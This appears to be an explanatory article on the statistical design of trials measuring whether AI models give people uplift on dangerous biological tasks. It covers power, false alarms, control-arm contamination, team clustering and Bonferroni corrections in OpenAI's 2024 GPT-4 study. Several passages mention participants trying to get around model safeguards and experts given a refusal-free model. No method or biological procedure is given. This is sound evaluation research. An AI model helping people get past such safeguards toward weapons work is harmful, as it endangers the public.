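# Statistical Significance and Power in Trials of AI Biological Uplift

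## What an uplift trial tests and the two errors it can make

An uplift trial tests whether access to an artificial intelligence (AI) model helps people do dangerous biological work better than they could with existing resources, chiefly the internet. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can explain a laboratory procedure or suggest why it failed. Uplift is the improvement that the model causes. To measure it, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without a model, then compare how well the two groups do.

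Developers and governments ask the question because the answer affects how they handle a model. Many AI companies have safety policies that set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies have also promised to test for such abilities in voluntary commitments to the White House, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI relies on the same kind of test. McCaslin and colleagues want published results to keep governments from being too cautious or not cautious enough, and a trial can mislead in either direction.

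A cheaper test, called a benchmark, is to ask the model a fixed set of questions and mark its answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the best models already outperform experts on some biology benchmarks. But only an experiment with people can show whether they can use what the model knows. A novice may not know what to ask, or may have correct instructions and still fail at the bench.

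Organisations define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI Safety Institute ties the term to harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model, with no human participants. For statistical purposes, uplift is a difference between two groups of people, and the measured difference can be zero or negative.

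### How a trial runs

Suppose a developer recruits 100 science students who have never worked in virology. A computer randomly assigns 50 to the control arm, which has only the internet, and 50 to the AI arm, which has the internet and the model. If the students chose their own arm, the more motivated ones might choose the AI arm, and the effect of their motivation would look like uplift. With random assignment, a difference between the arms can only come from the model or from chance.

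All 100 students then take the same written test, scored from 0 to 100, in which they plan a laboratory procedure. Real trials vary widely at this step. Hong and colleagues randomized 153 novices, 76 to the control arm and 77 to the AI arm, and had them work in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants received the objective of each task but no protocol, and had to work out themselves which materials they needed.

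Graders mark the work without knowing which arm it came from, because a grader who expects the model to help may mark AI-assisted answers a little more generously, and those extra marks would be counted as uplift. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), for instance, the expert graders did not see whether a participant had used the model. No design can hide this from the participants themselves.

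Suppose the AI arm averages 46 marks and the control arm 40, a difference of 6 marks. Whether that is a lot depends on how much individual students' scores vary, so statisticians often divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of that spread. If the standard deviation is 20 marks, the standardized effect size, written d, is 6/20 = 0.3. Researchers can compare d across tests with different scales, but they can't tell from d alone whether 6 marks would matter to someone trying to make a weapon.

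Two random groups of 50 students would differ by a few marks even if nobody had a model. The statistical test asks how easily luck alone could produce the observed difference. It starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that the researchers try to reject, which in most uplift trials is that the model gives no uplift. With 50 people per arm, the difference between the two averages has a standard error (the typical size of its chance fluctuation) of

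20 × √(2/50) = 4 marks.

The observed difference of 6 marks is therefore 1.5 standard errors above zero. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the null hypothesis is true. In the invented trial it is about 0.067 under the normal approximation, which treats chance fluctuations as following a bell curve. This p-value is one-sided, so it counts only differences in favour of the AI arm.

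Before the trial, the researchers fix a significance level, or alpha, and they declare uplift only if the p-value falls below it. With the usual alpha of 0.05, the difference has to exceed 1.645 standard errors, or about 6.6 marks. The students in the AI arm were ahead by 6 marks, so the result is not statistically significant and the researchers do not declare uplift.

A confidence interval gives a fuller account of the same data by showing the range of effects reasonably compatible with the result. The method for calculating a 95% interval produces a range that contains the true effect in 95% of repeated trials. Here the interval runs from 6 − 1.96 × 4 to 6 + 1.96 × 4, or roughly −2 to +14 marks, so the trial is compatible both with no uplift and with uplift more than twice as large as observed.

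### The four possible outcomes

The model either gives uplift or does not, and the researchers either declare uplift or do not, so there are four possible combinations. Two of these are errors. Researchers make a type I error, or false alarm, when they declare uplift that does not exist. They make a type II error, or miss, when they fail to declare uplift that does.

Alpha sets the false-alarm rate. If the model is useless, 5% of trials like the invented one will still show a difference above the cut-off by luck. The miss rate depends on the size of the real uplift, because a large uplift is easier to detect than a small one, so researchers have to choose a size before they can calculate it. Power is the probability that the test detects uplift of that size, and the miss rate is one minus the power. Suppose the real uplift is 10 marks, so d = 0.5. The observed difference will then scatter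 around 10 with a standard error of 4, and it will exceed the cut-off of 6.6 marks in about 80% of trials.

| | Researchers declare uplift | Researchers do not declare uplift |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives no uplift | False alarm (type I error): 5% | Correct result: 95% |
| The model gives 10 marks of uplift | Correct result (power): 80% | Miss (type II error): 20% |

The percentages in each row add up to 100 because each row describes a different state of the world. The table doesn't show how likely the model is to belong in one row or the other. The bottom row depends on the size of the uplift. If the model adds 5 marks instead of 10, the same trial misses the uplift about 65% of the time, while the false-alarm rate stays at 5%.

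### Fewer false alarms, more misses

A developer that wants fewer false alarms can lower alpha. This raises the cut-off, so fewer lucky results pass it, but the trial is also more likely to miss real uplift. The next table shows the effect for a real uplift of 10 marks, with 50 and with 100 people in each arm.

| Alpha (false-alarm rate) | Cut-off, 50 per arm | Miss rate, 50 per arm | Miss rate, 100 per arm |
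|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5.1 marks | 11% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 6.6 marks | 20% | 3% |
| 0.01 | 9.3 marks | 43% | 11% |
| 0.001 | 12.4 marks | 72% | 33% |

With 50 people per arm, lowering alpha from 0.05 to 0.01 prevents four false alarms in every hundred trials of a model that gives no uplift, but it more than doubles the share of trials that miss a 10-mark uplift. At 0.001, the cut-off is higher than the real uplift, so researchers declare an uplift only when chance exaggerates it.

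Adding participants makes it possible to reduce both false alarms and misses. With 100 people per arm, the standard error falls from 4 marks to 2.8, and an alpha of 0.01 then gives 1% false alarms and 11% misses, compared with 5% and 20% in the original trial. Better data have the same effect. If clearer tasks and more consistent grading reduced the standard deviation from 20 marks to about 14, a trial with 50 people per arm would have about the same error rates as one with 100 per arm at the original standard deviation. Without more participants or better data, reducing false alarms increases misses. *A Power Primer* (Cohen, 1992) gives the general rule that any three of sample size, alpha, effect size and power determine the fourth.

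### What a p-value does not mean

Researchers calculate a p-value on the assumption that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot also be the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The p-value of 0.067 therefore does not mean there is a 6.7% chance that the model gives no uplift. For the same reason, "not significant" does not mean "safe", though that reading is even more tempting for a developer hoping to release a model. Arslan and Zenker (2024), in *Cohen's Convention, the Seriousness of Errors, and the Body of Knowledge*, call this mistake the p-value fallacy. In its most common form, people take a p-value below 0.05 to mean that the effect is more than 95% likely to be real.

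The invented trial shows how misleading it can be to read "not significant" as "no uplift". The observed difference of 6 marks is 1.5 standard errors from the average expected with a useless model, but only 1 standard error from the average expected with a model that gives 10 marks of uplift. Under a normal distribution, the observed result is therefore nearly twice as probable with a 10-mark uplift as with none. The result is still "not significant" because alpha is set to require strong evidence before anyone may declare uplift.

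The probability that a model is harmless, given its test result, depends on how common harmful models are. Suppose 100 models are each tested in a trial like this one, and 50 give 10 marks of uplift while 50 give none. About 57 of the trials will be non-significant, and in 10 of those, or 17%, the uplift is real. If 90 of the 100 models give uplift instead, about 27 trials will be non-significant, and 18 of those, around 65%, are misses. A non-significant result is therefore fairly reassuring only in the first case, although alpha and power are the same in both.

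In the main result of Hong and colleagues, 4 of the 77 people in the AI arm completed the core sequence of tasks, against 5 of the 76 in the control arm, with a one-sided p-value of 0.759. This means that if the models gave no help, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI arm about three times in four. It does not mean there is a 76% chance that the models gave no help. A high p-value is unsurprising here because the AI arm did slightly worse than the control arm. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI arm's success rate to the control arm's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with the models greatly reducing the success rate and also with them doubling it.

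Researchers in other fields have long treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect. Cohen describes a 1989 review by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer of 54 psychology articles. In seven of the studies, the researchers predicted no effect and took a non-significant result as confirmation. The median power of those tests to detect a medium effect (d = 0.5 when comparing two averages) was 0.25. A test with that power misses such an effect three times out of four, so finding none was very weak support for the prediction.

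### Where 0.05 and 80% come from

The British statistician Ronald Fisher first formally stated the 0.05 level in his 1925 handbook for research workers. On a bell curve, chance produces a deviation of more than 1.96 standard deviations, in either direction, 1 time in 20. Fisher (1925) rounded the figure to 2 and wrote that "it is convenient to take this point as a limit", without further argument for the number. *On the origins of the .05 level of statistical significance* documents that researchers had used similar limits since about 1900. They stated them in "probable errors", an earlier unit of spread, and three probable errors are about two standard errors. Fisher did not want a fixed rule, and Creative Wisdom's *Beyond Fisher* cites a 1956 passage in which he denied that a scientist applies one level in all circumstances.

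Fisher also saw that small effects would be missed when there was too little data, and he said that lowering the standard of significance would not fix this. He was right that a looser standard adds no information. It catches more real effects, as the table of miss rates shows, but it also produces more false alarms.

His method could not give a rate for misses because it compared the data only with the null hypothesis. In papers of 1928 and 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson added an alternative hypothesis, which made it possible to calculate how often a test would miss a true alternative. Few researchers did the calculation. The American psychologist Jacob Cohen reviewed the 1960 volume of a psychology journal and found an average power of 0.48 for medium effects, which he compared to tossing a coin.

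Cohen proposed 80% power as a general convention in 1965. With an alpha of 0.05, this allows a miss rate of 20%, four times the false-alarm rate. In a passage that Arslan and Zenker quote, he explained that he chose this ratio on the idea that false alarms are about four times as serious as misses. He thought this matched the usual scientific view that it is worse to find something that is not there than to miss something that is. In 1992 he added the practical reason that much higher power would require more participants than most investigators had the resources to recruit.

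Arslan and Zenker accept that tight budgets explain the 20% figure but deny that tight budgets justify it. They think the better argument for it is that a false discovery stays in the published record until someone corrects it, while a missed discovery usually goes unpublished and misleads fewer people. They doubt that this argument is good enough even for psychology, where they would prefer small and equal error rates.

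The argument is even weaker for an uplift trial, because a developer may release a model after the trial fails to detect real uplift. Cohen proposed 80% power only for an investigator with "no other basis for setting the desired power value". A developer looking for early signs of danger does have another basis. OpenAI said after its 2024 study that misses in such evaluations may be far more harmful than false alarms.

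## The control group and what counts as access to AI

The error rates in the invented trial are based on the assumption that the two arms differ only in access to the model. In practice, some people in the control arm use AI anyway, some in the AI arm hardly use it, and the internet available to both arms now contains a good deal of AI. These departures from that assumption change the size of the difference the statistical test has to detect.

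### Why a high score is not uplift

Suppose the invented trial had no control arm. The 50 students with the model average 46 marks, and the graders find their plans alarmingly good. Nobody could tell how much the model contributed, because the same students might have averaged 40 or 46 with a search engine alone. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) mentions an early study of this kind, a 2023 classroom exercise in which chatbots produced dangerous information for non-scientists. Such an exercise can show that a model gives out information, but not that people would not have found it elsewhere.

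Gupta and colleagues asked non-experts to write attack plans in four domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), using either a model that had not yet been released or an ordinary search engine. By one measure, the model gave expert-level instruction across the domains. But when they compared the plans with the control group's, they confirmed a material uplift only in the radiological domain. Without that comparison, the results in the other three domains might have looked just as worrying.

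A cheaper alternative is to test the same people before and after they get the model. Gupta and colleagues used this comparison alongside the usual one. One group wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second. The researchers counted the improvement as uplift, but people also improve a plan by spending another day on it. The control-only group did not return for a second day, so the researchers cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of the extra time.

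### What the control arm may use

Limiting the control arm to the internet is harder now that search engines show AI-written answers above their results. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of running uplift studies. They write that other fields have faced similar problems in choosing a control condition, but that the standard remedies are inadequate here, partly because people now use AI throughout their everyday work.

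Researchers can let the control arm use whatever AI is already public or ban all of it, and the measured uplift depends on which they choose. If existing chatbots add 8 marks to a student's score and a new model adds 10, the new model's uplift is 10 marks against a control arm with no AI but only 2 against one with the existing chatbots. A developer that wants to know what its own release would change needs the smaller figure. Required sample size grows with the inverse square of the effect, so measuring the smaller uplift with the same power would take 25 times as many participants, or 1,250 per arm instead of 50. If every new model is compared only with the one before it, small gains can also add up to a large one that no single trial detects.

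The biology trials have mostly tried to keep AI out of the control arm. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools in their laboratory trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) told control participants to search through Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries. The researchers also logged every query to the models on their own platform, but they could not rule out that someone had opened a chatbot elsewhere.

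### How much uplift contamination and non-use hide

The effect of imperfect separation is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let B be the average score without AI and D the true uplift for a person who uses the model. If a share c of the control arm uses AI anyway and a share u of the AI arm does not, the averages are

control arm: B + cD

AI arm: B + (1 − u)D

and the measured difference is (1 − c − u)D.

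Suppose 5% of controls use AI and 15% of the AI arm do not. The trial then measures 1 − 0.05 − 0.15 = 80% of the true uplift, so a real uplift of 10 marks appears as 8. To recover the original power, the researchers need 1/0.8² = 1.56 times as many people, or about 78 per arm instead of 50. The table gives other cases for the same trial and uplift, with an alpha of 0.05.

| Controls who use AI | AI arm who do not | Share of uplift measured | Power with 50 per arm | Participants needed to restore power |
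|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 80% | 1 times |
| 5% | 15% | 80% | 64% | 1.56 times |
| 10% | 20% | 70% | 54% | 2.04 times |
| 20% | 30% | 50% | 35% | 4 times |

The formula assumes that everyone would gain equally from AI and that any chatbot a control participant finds is as good as the one on trial. The dilution is greater than the formula predicts if the people who break the rules are the ones who gain most from AI, and smaller if control participants find only a weaker chatbot. If neither the model on trial nor other AI tools give any uplift, D is zero and there is no effect to dilute. Contamination and non-use therefore make a trial more likely to miss real uplift, but they leave the false-alarm rate at 5%.

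Leaving the non-users out of the analysis to repair the damage can make a useless model appear to provide uplift. Suppose the model is useless and both arms average 40 marks, but 15% of the AI arm never opened it because they had lost interest in the exercise, and these people average 23. The rest of the AI arm averages 43. If the researchers drop the non-users, they will compare 43 with 40 and report 3 marks of uplift, because they removed the least motivated people from one arm and kept similar people in the other.

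For this reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends an intention-to-treat analysis as the main result, which compares people by the arm they were assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. As a check, researchers can estimate the effect among compliers, the people who use the model if they are assigned to it and not otherwise. In the simple case above, they divide the measured difference by (1 − c − u), which corrects the estimate from 8 marks back to 10. This also raises the standard error from 4 marks to 5, so the result is still 2 standard errors above zero and the lost power is not recovered.

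The effect among compliers may matter more than the intention-to-treat result for judging danger, because a bored volunteer may ignore the chatbot, while someone trying to build a weapon has a strong reason to use it. Researchers need a record of who used what to calculate this effect, so the guidelines recommend activity logs or screen recordings. They also recommend defining compliance in advance, for example as using the assigned tool on more than 80% of tasks.

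### Refusals, shared answers and skill with AI

A participant whose model refuses to answer is in nearly the same position as one who never opened it. Whether refusals are a flaw in the trial depends on what the researchers want to measure. A trial that uses the public version of a model measures uplift with its safeguards in place. To measure what a user could do after getting around the safeguards, researchers need a version that answers, because refusals hide part of the uplift. The version can differ within one trial, as it did between the students and experts in OpenAI's 2024 study.

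Zhang and colleagues used commercial models and found that 89.6% of participants in the AI arm gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming safeguards. They treat this as evidence that safeguards hardly hinder people. The figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because it comes from a language model that labelled participants' written notes, and someone who ran into a refusal may not have written about it. The model also labelled 25% of participants in the AI arm and 22% in the control arm as having met refusals, though nobody in the control arm was supposed to have access to a model, so either many of the labels are wrong or some of the controls were using AI.

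Participants also talk to each other. If someone in the AI arm passes a useful answer to the control arm, control scores rise and the measured uplift shrinks, even though no control participant has used the model. If the answer circulates only within the AI arm, it can raise many scores there, which inflates the apparent uplift and makes the scores less independent than the test assumes.

Participants' skill with AI affects both the size of the uplift and the fairness of the comparison. Suppose practised users gain 15 marks and beginners gain 5. A trial with equal numbers of each would measure an average uplift of 10 marks, while a trial of the same model with 80% beginners would measure 7. Within a trial, chance may also put more of the practised users in the AI arm. The guidelines suggest that researchers measure AI skill before assignment and randomize separately within each skill level,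 so that both arms have a similar mix. Training everyone in the AI arm would also reduce the differences between users, but the trial would then measure the combined effect of the model and the training.

The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study left much of the models' ability unused. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model alone scored 0.492, while novices with access to several models scored 0.253. On LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about practical biology research, the scores were 0.605 and 0.422. People who know how to use AI well might have gained more from the same models, so an estimate from a group like this could understate their uplift.

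### Teams as the unit of analysis

Some uplift trials assign whole teams to an arm, since a real attack might involve several people. If each team submits one plan, the trial has one score per team, so adding people to a team doesn't increase the sample size, though it may improve the plan.

Mouton, Lucas and Guest ran a trial of this kind for RAND, reported in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024). According to Gupta and colleagues, RAND randomly assigned 15 red-team cells (teams playing the attackers) to plan a biological attack with either the internet only or the internet and a language model. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in the viability of the plans (p = 0.64). The models dated from the summer of 2023, so the result provides little evidence about the much stronger ones that followed.

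Even for the models of 2023, 15 teams could have detected only a very large effect. With 8 teams in one arm and 7 in the other, the standard error of the difference is √(1/8 + 1/7) = 0.52 standard deviations of the team scores. At a one-sided alpha of 0.05, such a trial has about 25% power to detect an uplift of half a standard deviation, and it reaches 80% power only if the uplift is about 1.3 standard deviations. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the normal approximation overstates power in small samples and because the 15 teams were of several types, so fewer are directly comparable. The invented trial needed 50 people per arm for 80% power at half a standard deviation, and a trial that scores one plan per team needs 50 teams per arm for the same power.

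Researchers can instead score every team member separately, but this helps less than it seems to. People in the same team share ideas and mistakes, so their scores resemble each other. Statisticians measure the resemblance with the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variation in scores that lies between teams. With m people per team and an intraclass correlation of ρ, the variance of an arm's average is larger by a factor of

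1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose the 50 students in each arm of the invented trial work in 10 teams of 5, and half the variation lies between teams. The factor is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so 50 students provide as much information as about 17 who work alone. The standard error rises from 4 marks to 6.9. If the researchers overlook this and keep the old cut-off of 6.6 marks, they will get a false alarm in about 17% of trials of a useless model instead of 5%. If they raise the cut-off to the correct 11.4 marks, the trial's power to detect a 10-mark uplift falls from 80% to about 42%.

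Members of one team will share what they learn even if they are assigned to different arms. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends choosing the unit of randomization to match the way people influence each other. If people influence each other within teams, researchers should randomize whole teams and account for the grouping in the analysis.

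### Comparing people with themselves

The invented trial uses a between-subjects design, in which each student works in only one arm. In a within-subjects design, each student does some tasks with the model and some without it. A strong student is strong in both conditions, so comparing each student's results across the two conditions removes much of the variation due to ability.

Testing each student both with and without the model can greatly reduce the number of participants needed. Suppose the two scores have a correlation of 0.5. With n students, the standard error of the average difference is 20 × √(2 × (1 − 0.5)/n) marks. For n = 25 this is 4 marks, the same standard error that the between-subjects trial reached with 100 students. The drawback is that a student who learned how a procedure works from the model on Monday still knows it on Tuesday, when they are supposed to be a control.

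Zhang and colleagues used both designs. Their 57 novices came in two groups and worked through eight sets of biology tasks on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest.

- Ten people, mostly without a science background, answered multiple-choice and written questions over two months, alternating between the control and AI conditions.
- The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. They did the coding and multi-step tasks, typically one task each, and stayed in one condition.

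Participants with AI scored higher on seven of the eight task sets. Overall, Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also report that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of roughly 3.4. The 4.16 is probably an odds ratio, since they describe the interval as one. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and going from 5% to 18% multiplies the odds by about 4.2. The improvement is large on either scale, but reading 4.16 as a ratio of accuracies overstates it.

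Ten people answered several hundred questions between them, and analysing their answers as if they came from several hundred people would be a mistake. In an invented example of about the right scale, each of ten people answers 20 questions in each condition, and accuracy rises from 5% to 17%. If all the answers were independent, the standard error of the 12-point gain would be about 3 points, and with ten times as many questions it would fall to about 1. But some people benefit from AI more than others. If individual gains have a standard deviation of 10 points, that variation alone contributes 10/√10 = 3.2 points to the standard error, and reducing that contribution requires more people, not more questions.

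A mixed model handles this by giving each participant their own baseline and their own gain from AI, and each question its own difficulty. Zhang and colleagues describe such models for their analysis of how participants wrote and worked, for example whether they corrected major errors. They treated the individual gain as optional, dropping it when the calculation failed. Leaving it out treats everyone's gain as equal, which makes the confidence intervals too narrow if gains differ. For the headline figure of 4.16, Zhang and colleagues state only that they adjusted for variability, so a reader cannot tell whether the interval reflects differences in how much AI helped each person.

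The coding tasks had more people, but only about 15 did each task, so each comparison had roughly the power of a trial with 15 teams. On the long virology task, the control participants scored 0.582 and the AI participants 0.534, which was not a significant difference. With so few people, this is weak evidence that AI did not help. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI made no difference because they gave everyone a research paper at the start, so nobody had to search the literature. If they are right, giving both arms the same material can remove uplift, just as giving the control arm a chatbot can.

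Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned the programmers to a condition and a task, but alternated the conditions in a fixed order for the ten people who answered written questions. Alternation balances the number of tasks in each condition, but it lets participants predict which condition comes next. These participants also took their tasks from a shared sheet that gave their starting condition. The model would have looked better if participants saved their effort for the AI tasks, and worse if they carried over knowledge from an AI task to the next control task.

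Participants knew which condition they were in, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that expectations may have biased their results. People without the model may give up because they feel disadvantaged, which inflates the measured uplift, or they may work harder to prove they can manage, which reduces it. Two details of the procedure make giving up the more likely response. Participants could stop when they judged that they had made no real progress since the last half-hourly check. And after every control task, the researchers asked them which obstacles an AI model might have helped them overcome, which reminded them that they lacked one. Most of the people on the written tasks were staff on hourly pay with no bonus for good answers, which gave them little reason to persist, although Zhang and colleagues argue that it also left them little reason to cheat.

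Low effort is unlikely to explain the whole gap. On a set of virology troubleshooting questions, novices averaged 0.051 without AI and 0.277 with it, and since the models often did better alone than with a novice, novices could gain a lot by copying the models' answers. The comparison with experts is less convincing because it mixes the effect of AI with the effect of extra time. Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four task sets that had expert scores, but the novices had at least an hour and a half per question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes.

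## Multiple-comparison corrections and the dispute over OpenAI's 2024 study

Most uplift trials produce more than one result because participants do several tasks, graders score each task in several ways, and researchers may recruit both experts and students. If the researchers test every combination separately, each test adds another chance of a false positive. OpenAI corrected for this in its 2024 study of GPT-4 and reported no statistically significant uplift. Critics replied that the correction had hidden a real effect.

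### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts, who had doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students with at least one university course in biology. Within each cohort, it randomly assigned 25 people to use the internet alone and 25 to use the internet plus GPT-4. The students given GPT-4 used the standard version, and the experts given it used a research version that answered dangerous questions without refusing.

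Specialists at the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Every participant answered all five in writing, in random order, within a five-hour session. The tasks concerned different biological agents, so nobody could combine the answers into a usable plan.

OpenAI compared the arms on five metrics. Graders gave scores from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether an answer included the key steps), completeness (whether it included the practical details) and innovation. The other two metrics were the time taken and the participant's own rating of the difficulty. An expert with a doctorate in virology graded the answers blind, and a second expert confirmed the scores.

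Under the study's accuracy scoring, a participant who missed a preliminary step got no points for later steps in that part of the answer. Walsh (2024) points out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right could score about the same as someone who found nothing useful. The rule makes sense for a process in which one failed step ruins the rest, but it discards information about partial knowledge, which probably made a modest uplift harder to detect.

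With the model, average accuracy rose by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students, and completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41, respectively. OpenAI interprets the completeness gains cautiously because language models write long answers, whereas people searching the internet don't always write down every detail they find. Innovation scores were low in both arms, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model saved time or made the tasks seem easier.

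The experts had a version of the model without refusals, so their larger gain in accuracy does not show that experts benefit more from AI. OpenAI noticed that students with the standard version spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its safeguards.

OpenAI then ran a one-sided t-test for each metric, task and cohort. A t-test works like the test in the invented trial, but it accounts for having to estimate the standard deviation from the sample. None of the differences passed the Bonferroni threshold. OpenAI repeated this with the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares the ranks of the scores instead of their averages, and got the same result. OpenAI adds in a footnote that if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so had not adjusted for multiple comparisons, the difference would have been significant.

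### Why many tests need a stricter threshold

Suppose GPT-4 gives no uplift at all. A single test at an alpha of 0.05 then has a 95% chance of avoiding a false alarm. If the researchers run m independent tests, the chance that they avoid one every time is 0.95 multiplied by itself m times, so the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^m.

If a model provides no uplift, the probability of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 40% across 10 independent tests and 92% across 50. Statisticians call this probability the family-wise error rate, where the "family" is the whole set of tests. A developer that ran 50 uncorrected tests on such a model would expect two or three significant results.

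The Bonferroni correction divides alpha by the number of tests. The reason it works is that the probability of at least one false alarm can never exceed the sum of the separate probabilities. With m tests, each at a threshold of α/m, that sum is

m × α/m = α.

The Bonferroni correction limits the overall false-alarm rate whether or not the tests are independent, which matters here because the same people did all five tasks. But when tests overlap, the correction is stricter than necessary. If 50 tests were identical, they would all succeed or fail together, so the false-alarm rate would be 5% without any correction. Bonferroni would needlessly reduce it to 0.1%.

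OpenAI does not state how many tests it corrected for. If it corrected across all five metrics, five tasks and two cohorts, there were 50 tests and the threshold was 0.05/50 = 0.001. If it corrected within each metric, there were 10 tests per metric and the threshold was 0.005. The table shows what each threshold means for a comparison with 25 people per arm.

| | No correction | Corrected for 10 tests | Corrected for 50 tests |
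|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for each test | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Smallest observed difference that is significant | 0.47 standard deviations | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Power of each test if the real uplift is d = 0.5 | 55% | 21% | 9% |

The standard error of each comparison is √(2/25) = 0.28 standard deviations, so a real uplift of half a standard deviation is 1.77 standard errors above zero. The uncorrected cut-off is 1.645 standard errors, and the corrected cut-offs are 2.58 and 3.09. Each test would miss such an uplift nearly half the time without a correction, and about 91% of the time with the stricter one.

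These figures are for single tests, but OpenAI had several chances to detect an uplift that appeared across tasks. If GPT-4 improved accuracy by half a standard deviation on every task in both cohorts, and a person's scores on any two tasks had a correlation of 0.3, at least one of the ten accuracy tests would pass the 0.005 threshold in about 82% of trials and the 0.001 threshold in about 54%. If only the experts gained, the figures would be 58% and 32%. The absence of any significant result is therefore some evidence against a general uplift of this size, particularly if OpenAI used the milder correction. It is very weak evidence against a smaller uplift or one confined to a single task.

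### What the footnote concedes

OpenAI attaches the footnote to a sentence about both cohorts, so "this difference" could mean the experts' gain, the students' gain or the two combined. It probably means the experts' gain or the combined gain. By a rough calculation, with 25 people per arm, the students' gain of 0.25 points would be significant on its own only if their average accuracy scores had a standard deviation below about 0.54 points, which would be remarkably narrow on a ten-point scale. The experts' gain of 0.88 points would be significant with a standard deviation of up to 1.9.

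Accounts of the study report different results. A press report quoted in *OpenAI says there's only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons* interpreted the footnote to mean that GPT-4 gave all participants a significant advantage in total accuracy. The Decoder's *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons* reported that the effects were too small to be significant and did not mention the footnote. A later review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), also lists the study simply as finding no statistically significant uplift.

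Walsh reports the criticism of the correction and writes that the results would have been significant without it. That claim is broader than OpenAI's footnote, which covers only total accuracy. OpenAI makes no similar concession about completeness and does not say how many of the individual tests would have been significant at 0.05.

### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, published a detailed criticism soon after the study appeared. He accepted the design for the sake of argument but disputed the analysis. In his view, the Bonferroni correction protects against fishing expeditions, in which a scientist with no clear hypothesis makes many comparisons and reports the one that happens to be significant. He argued that OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis from the start, that people with a language model give more accurate answers. That hypothesis requires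 only one test and no correction, and the footnote implies that the test would be significant.

Marcus calls this the opposite of p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives a significant result. He thinks OpenAI made a significant result look non-significant, probably by accident. He also reports an academic friend's view that a combined analysis of all the accuracy scores would show a "massively significant" effect, because the AI arm was ahead in nine of the ten comparisons.

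OpenAI's analysis did not match its question. OpenAI wanted to know whether GPT-4 increases people's access to dangerous information, but each of its 50 tests addressed a much narrower question, such as whether students with GPT-4 gave more innovative answers about one stage. The correction also made the threshold for accuracy stricter because OpenAI measured other outcomes. If it had measured only accuracy and completeness, there would have been 20 tests and the threshold would have been 0.0025 instead of 0.001. The same accuracy scores could therefore have passed or failed depending on whether OpenAI also asked people how hard they found the tasks.

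The claim that total accuracy was the one obvious test is harder to accept. It looks obvious now partly because it came out significant. Beforehand, a researcher could have chosen total completeness, the experts alone, the students alone, both cohorts together, or the number of very high scores. OpenAI's report does not name a primary endpoint. If the critics would have been equally impressed by a significant total for accuracy or completeness, among either experts or students, then there were four tests that could have impressed them. With each test at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false positive for a model that provided no uplift could have been as high as 1 − 0.95^4 = 19%. A Bonferroni correction for these four tests would set the threshold at 0.0125. The footnote gives no p-value, so a reader cannot tell whether total accuracy would pass.

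*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns against exploring new metrics after the original ones show no effect. Testing total accuracy is a mild case of this, because it uses scores and a grading rubric that OpenAI had already fixed. Accuracy is also the first metric OpenAI lists and the one in its headline conclusion, and many researchers would have chosen to test the total in advance. A significant difference in total accuracy is therefore stronger evidence than one significant result picked out of 50, but weaker than the same difference in a preregistered test.

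OpenAI released its raw data, so anyone could calculate a p-value for each plausible total and see how much the results depend on which total is used. Neither Marcus nor Walsh reports having done this, and both argue from the published figures and the footnote.

Marcus supports his case with a simpler calculation. When OpenAI counted the experts who scored at least 8 out of 10, the AI arm had more of them on all five tasks. Five coins all land tails only 1 time in 32, he writes, so the result is significant "even by that crude measure". This calculation treats the five tasks as independent, but they weren't, because each arm's 25 experts did all five. If chance puts a few unusually knowledgeable experts in the AI arm, that arm is likely to lead on every task.

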